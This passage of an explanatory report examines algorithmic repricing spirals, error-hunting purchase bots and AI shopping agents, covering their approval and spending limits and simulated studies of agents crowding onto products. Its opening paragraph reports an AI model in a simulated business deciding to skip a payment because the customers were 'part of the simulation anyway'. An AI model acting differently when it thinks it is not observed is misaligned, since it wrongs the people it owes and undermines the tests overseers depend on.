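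A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is in a simulation. In one of Andon Labs' runs, Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway." It might be more careful with real customers, or it might behave worse in a real business, where people are unlikely to read its reasoning as closely as the researchers did.

None of these experiments recorded a runaway exchange between different owners' language models in a real market. Such an exchange could be hard to recognize from prices alone. Eisen recognized the formulas behind the textbook's price by their constant ratios. Language models would probably choose rounder numbers and vary the ratio, so a spiral between them might look like two people making strange decisions. An investigator would need the instructions and messages from both sides to identify one with confidence.

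## Why early price spirals did little harm, and whether automated buyers change that

The price on a product page is an offer, and it costs nobody anything until a buyer accepts it. Nobody had to pay $23.7 million for the textbook in 2011. Its sellers missed a sale or two while their prices were that high, and anyone who needed the book could buy a used copy for $35.54.

A price that is too low attracts buyers, so the penny prices of 2014 cost sellers money within hours. According to The Conversation's *Amazon price glitch*, some sellers reportedly feared bankruptcy if they had to fill every order at those prices.

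Price increases do the most harm when people keep paying them. Amazon's Project Nessie allegedly added over $1 billion to the company's profit through increases that shoppers accepted. A textbook priced at a million dollars won't sell unless the buyer is a program that has to buy and has no price limit. In *B2C2 v Quoine*, a program of that kind paid 250 times the market price for ether. Automated buyers could therefore make extreme prices more dangerous than they were in 2011.

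### The cost of a pricing mistake

When a price falls below cost, the seller's direct loss is

units ordered × (cost − price) × (1 − share of orders canceled).

Suppose a seller lists goods that cost it £15 each at 1p, so it loses £14.99 on every unit it ships. The order numbers in this table are invented.

| Buyers | Units ordered | Share canceled | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 80% | £59.96 |
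| Bots | 500 | 80% | £1,499 |
| Bots | 500 | none | £7,495 |

If 500 orders came in, the seller would have to cancel all but four of them to keep the loss at £60. A price floor is more reliable. With a floor of £14, the seller could ship all 500 units and lose £500.

The formula leaves out delivery, marketplace fees and the cost of disappointing customers. According to The Conversation, some retailers that refuse mispriced orders offer a small amount of compensation with the apology. A £5 voucher for each of 400 canceled orders would cost £2,000, more than the loss on the 100 orders that shipped.

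Sellers' reported losses sometimes include profit they had hoped to make. The seller whose £199.99 product went on sale at £19.99 reported losing £59,400 on 330 units, or £180 a unit, which is the difference between the two prices. If each unit had cost the seller £140, the direct loss would have been about £39,600.

Buying bots mainly increase the number of units ordered. They could make cancellation more or less likely. Orders placed at 3 a.m. may ship before the seller wakes up, but a burst of 500 orders is easier to notice than a burst of 20.

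Courts might also treat some bots' owners less favorably than ordinary shoppers. In *B2C2 v Quoine*, the Singapore courts judged a program by what its programmer knew. Under that approach, someone who built a bot to find pricing errors would struggle to deny knowing that a penny price was a mistake. A shopper who had only asked for a discount would have a better defense.

### Bots that hunt for pricing errors

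Some bots order free or mispriced goods without asking their users about each item. One service looks for free items on Amazon and tries to order them for all its members at once, according to FreebieFlow's *Frequently asked questions*. If stock is short, only some members get the item. Members can cancel or return an item they don't want, but only after the bot has ordered it.

This is close to the worst case in the table for a seller with a pricing mistake. A service with 500 members could place 500 orders at once, even though no member had decided they wanted the product.

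Resellers use other bots to buy goods they expect to resell at a profit, such as trading cards and limited sneakers. Resell Calendar's *Amazon Rolls Out Auto-Buy Feature for Prime Members* says paid bots can take several units at a time. Businesses can also connect their own software to a service such as Zinc, which places orders with retailers automatically. Zinc limits how many orders an account can place in a short time, but says larger quantities go through faster in a single order. Limiting the number of orders would therefore not be enough to protect a seller's stock.

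A limit on units per order might help more. The 330 units at £19.99 sold in about 40 orders, an average of eight each. If the seller had allowed one unit per order and no buyer had ordered again, the loss by the seller's own measure would have been about £7,200.

It is unclear how many of those buyers used bots, because neither seller published evidence of who was buying. The seller whose price cut lasted one minute blamed bots that search for pricing errors, and few people could have found the listing that quickly by chance. Bots are a plausible reason these mistakes became expensive so fast.

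### Which shopping agents buy without asking

Most shopping agents from large technology companies still need a person's approval for each purchase. The table draws on product pages from Amazon and Google, Modern Retail's *Amazon's shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026), and Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce*.

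| Product | When a person approves | What limits the price |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Auto Buy | Once, when setting the target price | The target price |
| Amazon's Scheduled Actions | At checkout, after the agent fills the cart | The shopper's own check |
| Amazon's Buy for Me | Before each order from another shop | The shopper's own check |
| Google's agentic checkout | Before each order | The total the shopper confirmed |
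| Meta's Muse | Before each order | The shopper's own check |
| Shops' apps in ChatGPT | Usually at checkout on the shop's own site | The shopper's own check |

Auto Buy is the only automated buyer in the table. A shopper might ask Amazon's assistant to buy a pair of dumbbells when the price falls to $25, and tick a box to confirm. The software checks the price every 30 minutes and places the order without asking again. When Modern Retail tested it, shoppers had 24 hours to cancel before the order shipped.

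A January 2026 forum post in *Amazon* (Cobalt_Blue_FF, 2026) lists further restrictions on Auto Buy. The feature worked only for members of Prime, Amazon's subscription program, and only for goods in Amazon's own warehouses. Each request covered one unit and lasted six months by default. A shopper could have up to 200 requests open, so 200 requests with a target price of $50 each would authorize up to $10,000 in purchases.

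Will Haire, who runs a marketing agency for online sellers, told Modern Retail that Auto Buy felt "a bit like handing the casino your credit card." Techlicious was more positive, because shoppers set the target price themselves and can cancel. The target price prevents overpaying, but it doesn't help people who have forgotten a request or no longer want the product.

Google also lets shoppers track a product until its price falls within their budget, but the software then notifies them instead of buying it. According to Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, the software buys only after the shopper has confirmed the purchase and delivery details. The order fails if the price then rises, but normally goes through at the lower price if it falls, so the limit sets a maximum price but no minimum. Google also says that a significant price change can stop a purchase, which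 might stop an order after a sudden fall to a penny.

OpenAI has moved away from handling purchases itself. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from shops such as Etsy without leaving ChatGPT. By March 2026 it was closing the feature and said the first version had not been flexible enough, according to Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026). It reportedly had trouble signing up merchants and keeping product data accurate. An agent that relies on outdated data could choose a product at one price and find a different price at checkout.

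Outside agents can also shop on Amazon. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes how Perplexity's Comet browser can search the store and place an order when its user asks. Amazon sued and won an order blocking Comet, but an appeals court overturned that order on 4 August 2026, and the lawsuit continues.

### Spending limits set in advance

Google is also preparing for purchases that nobody approves at the time of sale. Its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a shopper specify acceptable products or brands and a maximum amount to spend. An agent can then pay without a person clicking "buy", according to PPC Land's *Google's Universal Cart wants to follow you everywhere you shop*.

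In November 2026 Google introduced a Task mode for its Gemini assistant that can complete purchases within spending caps, according to Newsroom America. In the United States it can pay by card, using tokens from Visa and Mastercard in place of the card number (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). It is unclear how often Task mode asks for approval. In May, Google had promised that its Gemini Spark agent would not spend money automatically (Brown, 2026, *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive' AI agent to manage your Gmail*).

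A new page in Google Wallet lets people view and manage what Gemini has bought for them. *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that it was reaching American users in November. The page makes a mistaken purchase easier to find, but only after the payment.

A spending cap also leaves many decisions to the agent. In an example from PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), someone who asks an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not each choice the agent makes within it. The Legal Context Protocol records the terms an agent accepts and stops riskier choices until a person approves them.

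AP2 also keeps records. If a purchase is disputed, they can show what information each party had. But Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that these records don't solve the problem of an agent buying something its owner never approved.

### Purchasing software for resellers and institutions

Yaballe sells software that buys goods for resellers who advertise them before owning them. Once a reseller switches on auto-ordering, the software places orders through the reseller's Amazon accounts. Each order uses one prepaid credit, so the credits limit the number of orders but not the price of each order.

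Institutions tend to have stricter controls. The University of Kansas requires approval for orders that its staff place through Amazon Business. Amazon holds the cart for seven days. If approval takes longer, Amazon cancels any order that is by then outside the "safeguards," which presumably limit how much the price can change while the order waits. This process would protect the university from a runaway price if the approver checks the total.

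### Whether automated buyers would empty a seller's stock

Auto Buy could turn a short pricing fault into many orders. Requests can stay active for six months, so those made on different days could all trigger purchases within the same half hour. In 2014 the faulty software sent wrong prices for about an hour, long enough for Auto Buy to have checked each affected product about twice.

The effect of these waiting requests depends on how the price falls. Suppose a seller has 100 units that cost £15 each and sell for £20, and 100 shoppers have set target prices spread evenly between £10 and £18. If a fault drops the price straight to 1p, every request triggers at that price and the seller loses £1,499.

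If two repricers instead undercut each other by a penny at a time, and each takes 90 seconds to react, the price falls by only about 20p between Auto Buy's checks, so each shopper buys close to their target price. The average sale price is about £14, and the seller loses roughly £100 by the time the stock is gone. In a slow price war, automated buyers could therefore limit the damage by buying the stock before the price gets near a penny.

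This calculation assumes that each product has many waiting buyers. The retail analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas told Modern Retail that he doubted many people would find Auto Buy, because Amazon did not display it prominently. A shop with thousands of obscure products might have no waiting requests for most of them. Error-hunting bots would be a greater danger to that shop, since they don't need a shopper who wants the product.

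Auto Buy covers goods stored in Amazon's warehouses, the kind that caused the worst trouble in 2014. The 24-hour cancellation period may give Amazon more time to stop mistaken orders than it had then. But the period is meant for shoppers, and Amazon has refused some sellers' requests to cancel orders after a pricing mistake.

Bots that buy without approval are well documented. It is reasonable to infer that they can empty a shop faster than people do, but in 2014 shoppers already bought out some sellers' stock within about two hours.

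### Whether they would crowd onto one product

If many shoppers use the same language model, it could send them to the same product. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They showed AI agents eight products in random positions and asked them to pick a good one for a typical person, without naming a brand or budget.

If the agents had no preference, each product would get 12.5% of the purchases. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands got no purchases. If 1,000 shoppers delegated the choice to Claude Sonnet 4 under these conditions, about 450 would order the same watch. A seller with 200 in stock would run out, and rivals' repricing bots might then raise prices.

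The products' positions affected the agents' choices too. All three models favored the top row of the page, but different columns. Telling them to ignore position did not help much. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preferred row from the bottom to the top and moved a substantial share of purchases to different products. A model update could therefore change demand for many products on the same day, even if the products and their prices stayed the same.

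*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) argues that such biases are easier to exploit in AI agents than in people because the same model responds the same way in millions of purchases. In the paper's simulation, six sellers learned to promote their products while the shopping platform learned to rank them. The benefit to shoppers, measured as quality minus price, was 37% lower than in a fair market. Position accounted for most of this effect.

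However, the simulated buyer was a formula based on earlier experiments, and sellers' promotion tactics did serious harm only when the platform ranked products entirely by what sellers paid. When the ranking gave some weight to product quality, the tactics helped shoppers slightly. Real agents may also be less uniform than Affonso suggests, since Claude Sonnet 4 chose something other than the Fitbit in more than half of Allouah and colleagues' trials.

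Scarcity can make crowding worse. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a simulation by Aldridge in which agents with different instructions competed for ten headphone models, with one unit of each. An allocation method that relied on one common scale of preference had seemed adequate for the full catalog of 24 models, but for these ten it reached about 0.27% of the best possible result on the simulation's welfare measure. One agent did worse than it would have with a random choice.

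These studies give good evidence that agents can concentrate their purchases, but none tested a product at a thousandth of its normal price. Allouah and colleagues deliberately kept their price changes small enough to leave the market recognizable. An agent might treat a laptop priced at a penny as a bargain, or it might suspect a mistake or fraud and choose something else.

### Whether resellers would pass on a high price

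Automatic ordering can turn a rising price into a loss. Suppose a reseller finds a book for $20 and lists it at $25.41, a 27% markup like the one on the textbook. The original seller's repricer then raises its price to $25.37 to stay just below the reseller, and a customer orders the reseller's copy. After a 15% commission the reseller receives $21.60, so buying the book at the new price loses $3.77.

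If the original seller's price had jumped to $1,000, the reseller could have lost $978.40 if its software bought the item. The customer would still have paid only $25.41. A maximum purchase price of $21.60 would prevent any such loss, though the reseller would then have to cancel the order.

A reseller that buys before setting its own price can try to pass on the higher cost, but it needs a customer willing to pay. At $1,270, the book would probably sit unsold.

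Contracts that pay a supplier its costs plus a percentage are more vulnerable to runaway prices, because the customer has agreed to pay before knowing the price. Suppose a maintenance company's restocking software buys a $20 part for $1,000, and the contract adds 10% to the cost. The company bills its client $1,100 and earns $100 instead of $2. The company has little financial reason to make its software reject the high price, so the client needs a price limit or someone to check the bill.

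The tools for automatic ordering and the habit of adding a markup both exist. A runaway price passing through several such purchases remains conjecture.

### Whether a maximum price would stop an upward spiral

A buyer that keeps to a maximum price won't pay millions for a textbook, and experiments give some reason to trust agents to keep to one. Allouah and colleagues found that the newest models they tested made almost no errors when only one product on the page fitted the budget. Language models in negotiation experiments exceeded their budgets more often, perhaps because a seller was pressing them to agree.

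Agents also handle large price differences better than small ones. In another test by Allouah and colleagues, one product was cheaper than otherwise identical alternatives. When the difference was 1%, GPT-4o missed the cheapest product about 25% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 more than 63%. A random choice among eight products would miss it 87.5% of the time. With a 10% difference, the agents made far fewer mistakes. Newer models also did better than older ones, and all the models tested were over a year old by December 2026.

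A repricer that undercuts rivals by a penny may therefore gain little from such buyers. That could weaken the incentive for a price war, unless the marketplace still directs shoppers to the cheapest seller.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents can also request and compare many quotes at very little cost. An agent looking for the book listed at $33,634.25 on Amazon could have found it on AbeBooks for $17.76. But they also warn of congestion and of prices that sellers deliberately make hard to compare.

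An AI buyer can also choose the right product and still get a bad deal. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) studies an AI buyer in an artificial market with two sellers that can present the same cost through different fees. It measures the buyer's accuracy, the shopper's gain and the sellers' profits. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much extra an agent will pay because of a marketing cue, and finds that agents strongly favor the products they see first. A maximum price limits this overpayment but doesn't remove it.

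Comparing more sellers doesn't necessarily lower prices either. Guo and colleagues model three products of different quality, with an agent that chooses the best one for each shopper. Without AI, shoppers in the model sometimes give too little weight to differences in quality, which keeps prices down. The agent weighs those differences fully, so makers of better products can sometimes charge more. Because sellers set their prices only once, the model can't show whether prices would spiral.

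Automated buyers that compare prices would not necessarily stop two repricers from raising theirs. In 2011, shoppers were already refusing to pay, but the prices kept rising because neither program took account of sales. Buyers that compared every copy would have bought the used ones, and the two new ones would still have gone unsold.

A buyer could end a spiral early by buying the cheaper of the two copies, which would leave the other program without a price to multiply. But at the textbook's loop gain, a price of $100 reaches $127 after one round and $161 after two, so an agent with a limit of $150 would have to buy before the second round. Auto Buy would probably not help, because a shopper with a standing target of $150 would already have bought the book at $100.

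Buyers' limits could affect the spiral itself if a repricer lowered its price when nothing sold, but the cut would have to be large. At one round of repricing a day, the textbook's rules multiplied its price by about 5.3 each week. A 10% cut after every week without a sale would still have let the price grow almost fivefold a week.
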